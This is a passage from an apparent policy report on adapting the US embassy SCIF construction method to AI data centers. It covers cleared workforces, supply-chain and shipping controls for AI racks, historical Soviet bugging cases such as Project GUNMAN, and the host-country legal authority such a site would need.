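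The company may not need to shield every rack to the same standard. Gu and colleagues mention research on electromagnetic leaks from NVIDIA chips, but note that known attacks on the chips themselves typically assume the attacker already has direct access to them. An attacker would also have difficulty picking out one accelerator's signals among 51,000. Encryption keys are a more realistic target because they are tiny. The company could put the machines that manage its keys in a small, heavily shielded room and use lighter shielding for the halls, though Thiergart and colleagues would shield the rooms that hold the weights as well.

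These requirements are hard to reconcile with the methods companies use to build quickly, such as ordering prefabricated modules and connecting them on site. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center allows prefabricated SCIFs but warns that manufacturers may be wrong when they claim their products can pass accreditation without changes. The precast columns at the Moscow embassy are another reason to be cautious about parts from a factory that the buyer does not control.

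Companies also replace their accelerators every few years, and the next racks may need more power and water than the first. Each new pipe or cable would need another hole in the shielding. It would therefore help to include spare openings from the start, already fitted with filters and metal collars.

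## Who may build: cleared workers, watchers and guards

Once a company has decided which parts of a data center to secure, it has to decide who may work on them. Under the published rules for the embassy method, uncleared workers may do much of the construction, even of a SCIF, if specialists watch them and cleared Americans do the work that closes up the walls. For labor, the prevention premise therefore depends on the watchers as well as the clearances.

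### Three jobs on the site

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center has one set of rules for SCIFs at diplomatic posts and another for SCIFs elsewhere abroad, such as on military bases. The second set is the closer model for a company's data center, which would not fall under an ambassador's authority. Both sets describe the same three security jobs.

The site security manager is responsible for the whole project. The manager writes the construction security plan, inspects the site periodically, keeps a list of everyone who works there and reports violations to the official who will accredit the finished room. If a worker leaves the project under unusual circumstances, the manager has to report that too.

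Construction surveillance technicians, who hold Top Secret clearances, watch the uncleared workers. They are trained in the building trades as well as in surveillance, because someone who doesn't know how electricians normally run a cable won't notice an unusual route. The United States learned this in the early 1960s. According to Stars and Stripes' *From bugs to bombs, little-known Seabee unit protects US embassies from threats*, the Marine guards who oversaw construction at the Moscow and Warsaw embassies lacked the expertise to notice local workers installing networks of listening devices. Navy Seabees removed the devices in 1964 and 1965 and then began supervising construction themselves.

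Cleared American guards control the gates. They screen uncleared workers, vehicles and equipment on the way in and out, keep out banned items such as electronic devices, and inspect parts of the site at random. These guards need a Top Secret clearance at diplomatic posts and a Secret clearance elsewhere. Local guards supervised by cleared Americans may search workers' bags and toolboxes.

### General construction and finish work

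American citizens working for American firms are supposed to do the general construction of a SCIF abroad. They do not need clearances, but they must give the site security manager their personal details and, where local law allows, their fingerprints. On a new building, uncleared workers may install the main power and water lines, but someone has to observe them wherever a line enters the secure area and whenever they fill in a trench.

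The citizenship rule has exceptions. On a military base, the accrediting official may let foreign workers do general construction if the manager finds ways to offset the risk, and the standards for diplomatic posts also allow for foreign workers. The manager must then have their names checked against criminal and security files in the host country and against the CIA's records.

The rules are stricter for finish work, which includes closing up walls, taping wallboard and painting. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) adds flooring, ceiling tiles, light fixtures and air grilles to the list. Diplomatic posts follow separate standards, but elsewhere finish workers need a Top Secret clearance in Category I and II countries and a Secret clearance in Category III. Requiring clearances for painters makes sense because a painter is often the last person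 to touch a wall, and fresh paint can hide a patched hole.

Workers from some countries may not help build a SCIF, however clean their records. The ban covers countries that the State Department's threat list rates as a critical technical threat and those on a separate list of prohibited countries. At diplomatic posts, it also covers countries rated critical for human spying. The rulebook gives no reason, but a likely one is that a government can pressure a worker through relatives at home, and the Americans could hardly rely on that government's police files. The ban presumably excludes many honest people to keep out a few agents.

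A site where every contractor has a Top Secret clearance does not need surveillance technicians. This makes some sense, because the technicians are there to watch people whom the government has not investigated, and a Top Secret electrician has the same clearance as a technician. But nobody on such a site looks for tampering full-time, so the builder relies more on background investigations.

### Watching 1,000 workers

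The example's 1,000 workers would have about 300 watchers at the ratio the Soviets used in Washington, and 25 to 50 at the ratio the Americans used in Moscow. Neither ratio is an official standard. Under the current rules, the site security manager sets the number of watchers for each project.

The range in the number of watchers needed gets wider at larger sites. If the workforce grew in proportion to the power supply, a 1-gigawatt site would have 10,000 workers and need 3,000 watchers at the Soviet ratio or 250 to 500 at the American ratio.

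A company could reduce the number by clearing some workers and watching the others. Assume that 150 of the 1,000 workers do the most sensitive jobs, another 350 do other work in the secure area and 500 work outside it. The company could use cleared workers for the sensitive jobs, watch the 350 at the Soviet ratio and watch the 500 at the better American ratio of one to 20:

(350 × 0.3) + (500 ÷ 20) = 105 + 25 = 130 watchers

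| Plan | Cleared workers | Watchers | Total cleared people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Watch everyone at the Soviet ratio | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Clear the sensitive crews and watch the rest | 150 | 130 | 280 |

Clearing only the sensitive crews takes slightly fewer cleared people than watching everyone, and it protects the important work better. Watching everyone would also break the rule on finish work. All three plans also need guards. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or four people working 42 hours each.

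The mixed plan becomes less attractive if the company fears sabotage, because the secure area then covers most of the site. If all 850 uncleared workers were inside it, they would need 255 watchers, and the number of cleared people would rise to 405.

### A shortage of people with clearances

Few people are qualified to be watchers. In about 2016, the State Department's security service had 120 Seabees and 160 security technical specialists for 275 missions worldwide, according to *DS at 100* from AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association. The mixed plan would use the same number of people, 280, at one data center.

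The State Department also hires contractors. HigherGov's *Cleared American Guards (CAGs) and Construction Surveillance Technicians (CSTs)* lists a plan to award up to three contracts for guards and technicians with Top Secret clearances. A 2021 listing of the same name on the contract database DevelopmentAid puts their value at $2.5 billion over five years. If each person costs $300,000 a year, that would pay for about 1,700 people. But the listed value may be a ceiling that the department never reaches, so the real workforce could be much smaller. These workers also already have embassies to protect.

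The government does not appear to publish a count of cleared electricians, pipefitters or drywall installers. About 500 Americans were building the key portions of the Beijing embassy in 2006, which is a rough guide to how many cleared workers one project could assemble. A data center built entirely by cleared workers would need twice as many at its peak, and several companies might be building data centers at once.

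Preparing new people would take time. In its advertisement *Construction Surveillance Technician (CST)*, the contractor Continuity Global Solutions asks for people who already hold an active Top Secret clearance. If a Top Secret investigation took eight months and a fifth of applicants dropped out or failed, a company that needed 150 cleared workers would have to put forward about 188 people eight months ahead. Some of them might be on site for only a few weeks. That is easier for a government that can send the same crew from embassy to embassy than for a company with one building.

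The government normally investigates people because they need access to classified information, either as its own employees or as a contractor's. A company whose model weights are not classified could not submit its construction workers for these investigations on its own. It would need the government to sponsor the project, or it would have to rely on private background checks.

### Migrant workers in the Gulf

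Construction companies in the Gulf rely heavily on migrant workers, many of them from South Asia. Under the SCIF rules, a builder could not use these workers for general construction without an exception from the accrediting official. Those from a country with a critical rating could not work on the secure area at all. Because the ratings are classified, a private company could not look up which nationalities to exclude.

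Even with an exception, these workers would be hard to check. The United Arab Emirates may have little on file about an electrician who arrived from Nepal six months ago, and the company cannot search the CIA's records itself. If the electrician works for a subcontractor of a subcontractor, the company may not know in advance who is coming to the site. Many migrants also borrow money to pay recruiters for their jobs. A spy service could recruit such a worker by offering to pay off the debt, which would cost far less than recruiting an engineer in California.

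The embassy method is hard to use in the Gulf because it depends on knowing a lot about each worker, and the Gulf's construction industry can replace workers quickly without knowing much about them. This is no reason to think migrant workers are less honest than Americans. A company could keep its usual contractors for roads, warehouses and housing, and bring in workers with longer documented histories for the secure halls. China did something similar when it sent its own workers to build the core of its embassy in Washington.

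### The jobs that matter most

If a company can find only 150 cleared workers, it should use them where an uncleared worker could do the most harm. There are three obvious candidates.

The first is closing up walls, floors and ceilings, because this is the last time anyone can easily see what is inside. A cleared worker could still put wallboard over a tampered cable, so someone has to inspect the space immediately beforehand, and the cleared crew has to close it before anyone else gets in. Even this would not have solved the main problem in Moscow, where the devices arrived inside the concrete.

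Cleared workers should also do the work where power and optical fiber enter the secure area. A hidden device that sends large amounts of data needs a route out and probably a steady supply of electricity, and these entry points are good places to get both. There are also few enough of them to guard. A data center might have only two or three entrances for its outside fiber, so a small crew could install the cables there while a technician photographed each connection.

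Installing and connecting the servers is the third candidate. The list of finish work does not mention it, because the drafters were thinking about rooms, but it gives a worker much closer access to the model weights than plastering does. It takes a lot of labor, though perhaps not an impossible amount. Assume one network connection per accelerator and 10 minutes to make and check each one:

51,000 connections × 10 minutes = 510,000 minutes, or 8,500 hours

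A crew of 20 people working 40 hours a week would finish in about 11 weeks. The estimate leaves out power, cooling and faulty parts, but even if the job took three times as much labor, 60 people could finish it in the same 11 weeks.

The company should probably add the alarm system to the list. Although the system holds no secrets, an installer could build a blind spot into it and return later undetected. The Department of Defense requires alarm installers abroad to have a Top Secret clearance, or a Secret clearance and an escort.

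Clearing only the workers who do these jobs would probably give a company most of the protection against theft that it could get from clearing everyone, because most uncleared workers would never touch a data cable or be the last to see inside a wall. This would do less to stop sabotage of the power and cooling equipment, which might be far from the server halls.

### The Marine guard case

The best-known insider in the Moscow embassy's history was one of its Marine guards, Sergeant Clayton Lonetree. He had such a good reputation that his superiors chose him to help guard the 1985 summit between President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. That November he met Violetta Seina, an embassy telephone operator and translator who also worked for the KGB, according to ADST's *Caught in a Honeypot* (2014). They began a relationship, which was against the rules for Marine guards, and she introduced a KGB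 officer to him as her "Uncle Sasha". Lonetree gave the KGB floor plans of the embassy. After he transferred to Vienna in 1986, he passed on blueprints of the embassy there and bags of secret cables due to be burned.

Lonetree confessed to the CIA's station chief in Vienna in December 1986. The following March, a second guard, Corporal Arnold Bracy, signed a confession claiming that he and Lonetree had let Soviet agents roam through sensitive parts of the Moscow embassy at night. The Pentagon recalled all 28 Marine guards from Moscow. In its April report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described a worst case in which Soviet agents had repeatedly spent hours in the embassy's most sensitive areas.

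That part of the case soon collapsed. Bracy withdrew his confession and said investigators had coerced him. In May the Marine Corps dropped the charges that Lonetree had let in Soviet agents, because the evidence was mostly hearsay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Marines Drop Some Lonetree Case Charges*. In June it dropped all the espionage charges against Bracy. More than 100 naval investigators had failed to find the independent evidence needed to support his confession, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Marines Drop Charges of Spying Against Bracy* (1987).

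Lonetree did spy, and a court-martial convicted him that August and sentenced him to 30 years in prison. After several sentence reductions, he went free in February 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *Embassy Guard Who Spied for Soviets Is Freed* described him as the only Marine convicted of espionage. The damage he did is less clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Lonetree, Embassy Guard Convicted of Espionage, Has Term Cut to 20 Years* reported that his lawyer produced documents at a later hearing indicating that it was small, but a defense lawyer would choose the most favorable evidence.

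The Lonetree case shows that someone can pass the government's checks and turn to spying afterward, but it doesn't prove that guards let the KGB into the embassy. A background investigation covers a person's past, and Lonetree met Seina after he had started the job. A clearance would have the same limit at a data center, whether the person holding it was a guard, an electrician or a surveillance technician.

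Officials could not wait for a court to decide whether the KGB had been inside the embassy, so they tore out its communications equipment and sent messages to Washington by courier. These measures and the worldwide investigation of Marine guards cost more than $100 million, according to Time's *No Entry*, even though the alarm was false. A data center company that learned one of its technicians had taken a bribe would face a similar decision about every machine the technician could have reached.

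The Senate committee thought the embassy's design had made the problem worse. The alarms depended on one Marine at the main guard post, which the committee called a "single human failure point". It recommended limiting tours in hostile countries to six to nine months, choosing guards with previous experience and giving them lie-detector tests when they left. That December, Congress ordered the State Department to set up special screening, counterintelligence training and limits on length of duty for guards at high-threat posts, according to the U.S. Code's *Diplomatic Security* (2017).

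The most useful of these ideas for a data center is that no one person should be able to defeat the system. Two people who must work together in the secure area can still conspire, but a spy service then has to recruit both. Bracy's confession described such a conspiracy, but he withdrew it and the charges were dropped, so the case is not evidence that working in pairs fails.

### Running the site after it opens

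The KGB used local employees to reach the guards. Seina worked at the embassy, and Bracy said the woman who tried to recruit him was a cook there. The embassy had employed more than 200 Soviet citizens in support jobs, while the Soviet embassy in Washington also used Soviet citizens for the same kinds of work. In June 1985, an FBI expert told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that this gave the Soviets an advantage.

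The Soviet government made its citizens quit their jobs at the US embassy in the autumn of 1986 during a dispute over spying, according to a press clipping in the CIA's online archive. The committee then urged the State Department to replace local employees in other high-risk countries with Americans, and supported a funding request that included money to replace foreign computer operators.

A data center would have a harder time doing without local staff. Its operators have to replace failed parts, service pumps and generators, and respond to faults at any hour, perhaps for decades. A technician who works among the servers for five years has far more opportunity to compromise them than a builder who is there for five weeks. A company that builds with cleared Americans but then hires its technicians through a local agency would lose much of the security it paid for.

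It could divide the work by location, as embassies do. Local technicians could look after the offices, grounds and perhaps the cooling plant, while a smaller American crew did everything in the server halls. If three pairs of technicians must be in the halls at all times, there are six posts to fill. Each post needs at least four people to cover the week, so the minimum is 24 technicians, or about 30 with holidays and sick leave. A crew of that size seems able to replace about seven failed accelerators a day, as in the earlier example. It would also have to escort the outside specialists who come to service the equipment.

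Thirty people is a small group compared with 1,000 builders, but keeping the group staffed would be difficult. If the company followed the Senate committee's advice on short tours, it would have to fill 40 to 60 places a year:

30 places × 12 months ÷ 9 months = 40

30 places × 12 months ÷ 6 months = 60

Over 10 years, that would make 400 to 600 tours. Short tours give a spy service less time to befriend each technician, as the KGB befriended Lonetree. But unless the same people keep coming back, short tours also produce hundreds of former employees who know how the halls are laid out and guarded. A company might do better with longer tours, regular breaks at home and a rule that technicians must report any approach from a stranger and won't lose their jobs for doing so. Bracy said he had reported the cook's first approach but tried to deal with her himself the second time. The Marine Corps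 demoted him for that unreported contact.

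## Building materials, shipping and computer hardware

Cleared workers can unknowingly install a bugged component, so the embassy method also controls what builders buy, how they ship it and where they store it. These controls protect items well between a trustworthy supplier and installation, but they do much less against tampering at the factory, which is a bigger worry for AI hardware than for doors and wallboard.

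### What inspectors can check

Inspectable material is material that people on the site can check for hidden devices. They can look it over, X-ray it, test it with ultrasound or a metal detector, or break a sample apart. Non-inspectable material can't be checked on site, so the builder has to buy and ship it under security controls. The category depends partly on the site, so material that needs an X-ray is non-inspectable if the site has no X-ray machine.

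The National Counterintelligence and Security Center provides a checklist for inspecting building materials and furniture. Builders should pour sand and gravel through a mesh and occasionally use a magnet to check for metal. They should test at least 10 percent of the reinforcing bars for hollow spaces and destroy a random 3 percent of the stonework meant for the interior. They should also take apart any furniture with a built-in lamp.

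Custom metal parts are considered non-inspectable unless a construction surveillance technician watched them being made, presumably because an inspector has no standard version to compare them with. Precast concrete made off site is acceptable only if it comes from the United States under secure shipment or a technician watches the casting. This rule would have excluded the Moscow columns.

Builders may buy inspectable material from American suppliers without security restrictions, as long as they inspect it and lock it up before using it. They may not buy anything from a country that the State Department rates as a critical technical threat on its threat list.

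### Why builders choose at random

A supplier who knows that a particular door is for a SCIF can bug that door. Builders can avoid revealing which items are for the SCIF by ordering a general stock of materials for the whole site. As soon as a shipment arrives, cleared Americans pick some items at random for the secure area and take them to secure storage.

They may take up to 25 percent of the general stock this way in Category I and II countries, and up to 35 percent in Category III countries, where the technical threat is lower. They may take more only if they can inspect each item. The rulebook does not explain the percentages, but a limit makes sense. If 90 percent of the wallboard went into the secure area, a supplier could bug any sheet and expect it to end up there.

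Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 sheets of wallboard and the Americans pick 250. If the supplier has bugged one sheet, it has a 25 percent chance of reaching the secure area. If the supplier has bugged 10, the chance that at least one gets there is much higher:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94 percent

A supplier who is willing to bug many items can therefore still get past random selection, but the attempt is more expensive and easier to discover, because seven or eight of the 10 devices would probably end up in ordinary walls, where a carpenter might cut into one. Random selection works best when builders also inspect some of the stock.

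Builders may sometimes buy non-inspectable material locally too, though at diplomatic posts this is supposed to be exceptional. Cleared Americans choose a supplier at random, typically from three or more, and arrive without notice. They buy goods off the shelf and do not mention a SCIF. Under the rulebook, they should also avoid returning repeatedly to the same shop, since a spy service could notice the pattern and tamper with the stock.

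### From an American warehouse to a secure wall

If a builder needs circuit-breaker panels for a secure room in a Category I country and nobody on the site can inspect them, the construction security plan has to cover their journey there. *Concept to Clearance*, a March 2026 presentation by Brown, Ramirez and Bonham (2026) of the engineering firm AECOM, still lists buying, shipping and storage among the subjects for such plans.

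The fullest public account of the shipping rules is the Department of State's *12 FAM 350 Construction Security, Construction Materials, and Transit Security* (1994). It required any message linking materials to a controlled access area to be classified Confidential, which would have made it harder for a freight clerk to tell a spy which crates were meant for such an area.

After buying the panels from an American supplier, the builder can either have a cleared courier stay with the crate day and night or ship it unescorted in a "trapped" container, which has devices that reveal tampering. The 1994 rules required specially trained officers to install the devices and certify the container, and trained people to remove them at the other end. The builder should use American military transport if possible, then an American carrier, and a foreign carrier only as a last resort.

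At the site, the panels stay in a secure storage area until an electrician is ready to install them. This is normally a room with solid walls from floor slab to ceiling slab and a strong, locked door, under the control of Americans with at least a Secret clearance. A locked, alarmed and monitored shipping container inside a secure perimeter is also acceptable.

An escorted shipment counts as compromised as soon as the courier loses physical custody or direct sight of it. A trapped container counts as compromised if its devices show evidence of tampering or if it departs too far from its approved route or schedule. Suspicion of tampering alone is enough to bar non-inspectable contents from the secure area, although the Department of State allowed builders to use them elsewhere in the building. Builders could still use inspectable contents in the secure area after inspecting them again and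 getting permission.

The NSA estimated that a skilled Soviet technician could bug an embassy typewriter in half an hour. Rejecting panels that a courier lost sight of for an hour at an airport may therefore be reasonable, even if it wastes good panels.

### The bugged typewriters

The KGB was reading documents that Americans typed in the old Moscow chancery while inspectors and diplomats worried about the new one. The fullest public account is *Learning from the Enemy*, by the NSA historian Maneki (2012).

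In 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly government had found an advanced Soviet bug in equipment at its embassy. Maneki does not name the country, but according to Crypto Museum, a website about cipher machines and spy equipment, it was France, which had found the device in a teleprinter in Moscow that January. NSA officials reasoned that if the KGB would go to such trouble to spy on an American ally, it would do at least as much to spy on the United States.

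In February 1984, President Reagan approved Project GUNMAN, a secret plan to replace the electronic equipment at the Moscow embassy and bring the old equipment back to the United States for study. Most of the embassy's staff thought the replacement was an upgrade.

The NSA first had to get about 10 tons of new equipment into Moscow without giving the KGB a chance to alter it. The staff X-rayed each item and took it apart to create a record for later comparison. They coated some components with a material that would show tampering and sealed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy. They wrapped the crates in burlap, which marked them as diplomatic cargo and exempted them from Soviet customs inspection. The staples had microscopic markings, and light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened a door.

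Two cleared couriers accompanied the shipment to Frankfurt, where Americans guarded it in a warehouse until it could fly to Moscow in stages. After the first day of deliveries, the Soviets turned off the embassy's elevator for "maintenance", and the team had to carry most of the equipment by hand. At night they stored it in the attic, with alarms wired to the Marine guards' post. As far as the NSA knows, the Soviets never interfered with any of it.

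About 25 people then searched the old machines in trailers at NSA headquarters in Maryland. They expected to find a bug in the code machines. On July 23, 1984, a technician who had moved on to the typewriters noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits inside a metal bar that ran along its length. The next morning, his colleagues argued about whether it was a bug, because some typewriters had built-in memory circuits.

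Six of the 44 typewriters in that batch had bugs. Inspectors then found seven more in the Moscow embassy and three in the consulate in Leningrad, for a total of 16.

### How the bugs worked, and why inspectors missed them

A Selectric prints with a ball covered in characters. Small metal arms turn and tilt the ball to bring the right character to the paper, and each character needs a different combination of movements. The KGB replaced six of the arms with versions that had magnets in their tips. Sensors in the bar detected the magnets' movements, and the circuits converted each keystroke into a four-bit code. The device stored eight characters at a time, then sent them by radio to a nearby listening post.

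Four bits can distinguish only 16 patterns, far fewer than the characters on the ball, so the Soviets probably had to work out some of the text from probabilities. The bugs also could not detect spaces or hyphens. Maneki still considers the bugs a valuable source of information.

The bugs were very hard to find with standard methods. Their transmissions were too short for the Americans' radio equipment to pick up, and some of that equipment dated from the 1950s. The bugs used the same frequencies as Soviet television stations, and the KGB could turn them off remotely when inspectors were around. The bar that hid each bug looked like a single piece of metal.

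X-rays could reveal the bugs only if they covered the right part of the typewriter. In 1978 an American technician examined typewriters at the embassy and X-rayed the motor, switch and starting capacitor, because he assumed that a bug would draw electricity there. He missed the first bugs because they used batteries. The KGB later powered the bugs from the typewriter itself, which required changes to the switch and added the extra coil that led to the bug's discovery.

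Soviet intelligence most likely installed the devices while Soviet customs officials had the typewriters. Hyde described the machines as part of an "unsecured shipment". Maneki found no indication that any American helped. If none did, better background checks on the embassy's staff would have made no difference.

The first bugged typewriter went to Moscow in October 1976 and the last ones arrived in January 1984. The FBI could not establish who had used them or where, partly because the State Department destroyed such records every two years. Ambassador Hartman told members of Congress that the incident was less serious than people believed. He may have been right, but without those records neither he nor his critics could properly assess the damage.

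The case suggests that equipment can matter more than the building's structure. The KGB spent years bugging the new chancery, but inspectors found the devices before diplomats moved in. The bugged typewriters took far less work and gave the KGB American documents for about eight years. They also gave more direct access to secrets, because they recorded what people wrote, which a microphone in a column cannot pick up.

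The Soviets understood this risk and banned electric typewriters for classified work at their own embassies. They sent manual ones abroad in diplomatic pouches and kept them in sealed containers.

In 1988 the State Department built a facility to inspect and package all equipment that handles unencrypted text before sending it overseas. The NSA expanded its work on tamper-evident packaging, including labels with holograms that are hard to copy. Such packaging works only if the people who handle it understand it. In 1984 an NSA chemist visited a Navy ship where the man in charge of code material had taken all of it out of its tamper-proof canister and praised the plastic bags that the canisters came in as excellent for storing fish bait.

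### Where an AI rack comes from

IBM had a typewriter factory in Lexington, Kentucky, and guarding the typewriters during shipping from there would probably have kept the KGB away from them. The parts of a modern AI rack come from all over the world, so there is no single route to guard.

Nvidia says more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries contribute to its Vera Rubin racks, each of which holds 72 accelerators like those in the 100 MW example. About 150 of the companies involved are in Taiwan, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the accelerators, which have 336 billion transistors each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Zuhair's *Here's a Look at One of the World's Most Complex AI Systems* reports that a single rack contains about a million components.

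The published SCIF rules cover building materials, so applying them to computers goes beyond their scope. They let a builder buy non-inspectable items from an American supplier without tracing the parts inside. A rack from Nvidia or Dell could therefore satisfy the wording even if most of its components came from Asia. Closing this loophole would leave no eligible suppliers, because no country makes every part of a rack.

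Like the wallboard supplier, however, a spy in one of those factories would have trouble choosing a target. Someone who solders circuit boards in Taiwan doesn't normally know whether a given board will go to Texas, Abu Dhabi or a university. Choosing becomes easier once a rack has a customer's name on it, and easier still once it has a delivery address. The typewriters already had a delivery address when the KGB got to them.

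The embassy method covers this last stretch well, and the number of racks is manageable. An Nvidia rack weighs nearly two tons, according to Particle News' *nvidia details vera rubin ai rack with 10x performance per watt*, so 714 racks would weigh about 1,400 tons, or 140 times as much as the equipment the NSA sent to Moscow. If a shipping container holds 10 racks:

714 racks ÷ 10 racks per container ≈ 72 containers

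The State Department planned 2,000 guarded containers for its Beijing embassy. A company could take custody of the racks at the final assembly plant and send them with couriers in a few large shipments. If a courier lost sight of one container, the company could follow the embassy rule and use its 10 racks, which hold 720 accelerators, in an ordinary hall or at a less sensitive site instead of scrapping them. However, the company would lack the exemption from customs inspection that protected the NSA's crates.

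Guarded shipping does not protect against tampering that happened before shipment. A government that controlled a supplier could alter every unit and activate only those that reached customers it wanted to spy on, so it would not need to choose targets in advance. The typewriter bugs could already be controlled remotely. But thousands of customers and repair technicians would have a chance to find the alteration, and one discovery could expose the entire operation. That risk might deter a government from using the method casually, but perhaps not against the most valuable targets.

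The former intelligence official quoted by Harris and Harris has a point in this case. Only full control from the mine to final installation would rule out such an attack, and no AI company has that control. Companies can only choose among measures that make an attack harder.

### Transformers, cables and controllers

The official checklist names transformers, switchgear, generators and circuit boards, but leaves each project to decide which are inspectable. The table gives a plausible classification for a data center with X-ray equipment.

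| Equipment | Can inspectors check it? | Main danger | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI racks | The boards, but not the inside of the chips | Theft of weights | Guarded shipping from final assembly |
| Network switches and optical transceivers | The boards, but not the inside of the chips | Theft of weights or keys | Random selection from a large stock |
| Data cables | Mostly | Hidden taps | Random selection and cutting open samples |
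| Cooling controllers | The boards, but not the inside of the chips | Shutdown | Separate purchase and guarded shipping |
| Large transformers | With difficulty | Shutdown | Watching the manufacturer build them |

A large power transformer is a steel tank full of oil, copper and iron that can weigh 100 tons, so X-raying one on site would be impractical. It is usually made to order, which rules out picking one at random from a shelf. The best precedent is the embassy rule on custom metalwork, under which a technician watches the item being made.

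A transformer's monitoring electronics are more worrying than its copper and iron. A transformer can't copy model weights, but a spy service that wanted to turn it off remotely would probably go through those electronics. The company could order the transformer without them and install controllers bought separately. The same approach would work for pumps and chillers. The controllers for a whole site might fit in one or two containers, which would be much easier to guard than the machinery.

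Network equipment needs more care than a buyer might expect from its price. If each of the 51,000 accelerators has one optical connection with a transceiver at both ends, the site needs 102,000 transceivers, each of which contains electronics and handles data. But transceivers are standard products that large companies buy in bulk for many sites, so a company could pick its 102,000 at random from a much larger stock.

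The company would also need a better inventory than the Moscow embassy had. When the NSA planned to replace the embassy's equipment, it found no central list of what was there, and the diagrams often did not match the machines delivered. A small box added to a cable is much more likely to go unnoticed if nobody knows which boxes belong there.

### Random selection for racks

Random selection is harder with racks. If a company followed the 25 percent limit, it would need a general stock four times the size of its secure site:

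714 racks ÷ 0.25 = 2,856 racks

A large cloud company might already be ordering 2,142 extra racks for several sites, though no company would buy that many just to confuse a spy. It could keep the racks identical and choose at random which ones to send abroad after the factory had finished them, so a spy at the factory would not know which those would be. This would add little expense, though it would make planning somewhat harder.

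Random selection would protect racks less than it protects wallboard. A bugged sheet of wallboard is useless to whoever planted the bug if it ends up in an embassy's cafeteria, but a rack in Texas may hold the same model as one in Abu Dhabi. Random selection helps most when the other racks run less valuable models or do unrelated work.

### X-rays

GUNMAN supports the use of X-rays, which found what radio searches had missed. It gives less reason to trust partial checks, given what happened in 1978.

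According to Particle News, each rack has 18 removable compute trays, so the site would have 12,852. Suppose a spy service had altered 10 of them and inspectors X-rayed a random 10 percent. The chance that the sample would include at least one altered tray is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

If the service had altered only one tray, the sample would have had a 10 percent chance of including it. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting widespread tampering but poor at detecting changes to a few carefully chosen machines. A sample of 10 from the 44 typewriters would have had about an 81 percent chance of including a bugged one, because the KGB had altered so many.

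The company could X-ray every tray. At 20 minutes each:

12,852 trays × 20 minutes ≈ 4,300 hours

Five machines running 80 hours a week would finish in about 11 weeks. The work could take place at a guarded warehouse while builders finished the halls, so it would not have to delay the opening.

Interpreting the X-rays would be harder than taking them. NSA technicians compared theirs with records of clean machines and still argued over the first bug. An AI company would need its own clean reference, perhaps a few trays that engineers had taken apart and compared with the manufacturer's design files. If the manufacturer's entire production had the same alteration, the reference would have it too. An X-ray of a board may show an extra component, but it is unlikely to reveal a small change among 336 billion transistors.

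### Attestation

Attestation can detect some problems that an X-ray can't. Each chip generates a signed report about itself, which the buyer compares with the manufacturer's records when the chip arrives. This can reveal a counterfeit or swapped chip, or a change to the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. A computer can check all 51,000 accelerators quickly.

NVIDIA's rack-wide protection should make it harder to add an unauthorized processor to a rack or eavesdrop on the connections inside it, but it does not cover everything that someone might attach to a board.

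The bugged typewriters were genuine IBM Selectrics with a few altered parts, and the bugs detected the mechanism's movements without changing what the typewriter printed. If a Selectric could have produced an attestation, it might well have passed. Attestation could similarly miss an implant that drew power from a server board and recorded nearby signals, as long as the implant left the chips and their firmware unchanged.

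Attestation also depends on keeping the keys that sign the reports secret. TEE.fail extracted one from an Intel processor and used it to pass Nvidia's check. A spy service that could do the same during shipping might make an altered machine look genuine. The manufacturer's signature shows only that the chip is what the manufacturer meant to ship, so it doesn't protect against a design that someone has corrupted.

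X-rays and attestation work better together because they fail in different ways. To evade both, an attacker would have to hide a change inside a chip without affecting its attestation, which probably requires access to the chip's design or manufacture. A top intelligence service could do this, but it is much harder than opening a crate at an airport for half an hour.

### Proven tampering and suspicion

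Intelligence services alter equipment on its way to a customer, as they did with the typewriters. In 2014 journalists published a leaked NSA document from 2010 that described how the agency intercepted servers and routers bound for foreign targets, installed implants and sent the packages on.

The evidence for tampering inside factories is more disputed. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Harris and Harris's warning about Chinese "trojan horses" may be correct, but outsiders can't verify it either.

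This record is a reason to begin with shipping, where there are proven cases and the embassy method offers a good defense. A company can control 72 containers even if it can't control 350 factories. The record doesn't show that factories are safe, since a change inside a chip would be much harder to discover than a bar in a typewriter.

The company would have to keep doing so after the site opened. At the 5 percent replacement rate assumed earlier, the site would need about 36 racks' worth of accelerators a year, or four containers. The company could send a year's supply under guard and keep it in a secure storage area beside the halls. If it instead ordered each replacement when a part failed, it would send about seven accelerators a day to a known address, and a spy service would need to intercept only one parcel.

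## Legal control of the site and the host country's consent

A courier can stay with a crate of server racks only if the host country's customs officers allow it. Cleared workers need visas, and a builder can keep strangers off the site only if the police respect the restriction. The capacity premise therefore requires legal authority as well as money and time. Embassies get some of that authority from a treaty and must negotiate for the rest, while a private company must negotiate for nearly all of it.

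### What the Vienna Convention covers

The main treaty is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), in force since 1964. It makes an embassy's premises inviolable, which means the host country's officials may not enter without the head of mission's consent. The host may not search or seize the buildings, their contents or the embassy's vehicles, even with a court order, and it must protect the site from intruders.

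The embassy's archives are inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". Host officials may not open or detain a diplomatic bag, or arrest the courier who carries it. A bag must be visibly marked and may hold only diplomatic documents and articles for official use, but the convention sets no limit on its size. The NSA relied on the protection for diplomatic bags when it wrapped its crates for Moscow in burlap.

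These rights are most useful to an embassy once it is built. The host has to help a foreign government get premises, but only "in accordance with its laws", which leaves room for local permits, building codes and contractors. Inviolability covers buildings "used for the purposes of the mission", which may not include a building still under construction. Even if inviolability applied during construction, it would not have kept the KGB out of the Moscow chancery, because the Soviet workers were there with American consent.

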